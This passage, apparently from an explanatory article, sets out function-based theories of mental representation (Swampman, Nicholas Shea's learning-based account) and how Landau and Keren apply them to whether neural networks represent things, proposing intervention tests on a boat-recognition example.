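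One response to Fodor is that a representation gets its meaning from its function. On the traditional version of this view, evolution supplies the function, so a brain state means "dog" because it helped our ancestors respond to dogs. This seems to rule out meaningful representations in neural networks. It also seems to rule them out in Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary exact copy of a person, who forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp and so has no evolutionary history.

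Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also supply functions. Swampman's brain states would come to represent things as he interacted with the world and learned from his successes and failures. Networks could come to represent the world in a similar way, so Landau and Keren don't rule out that they do. They ask for evidence of how later parts of a network use a representation to do a task. In the boat example, researchers could alter the part of each network's activity that responds to water and check whether the network still recognises a boat.
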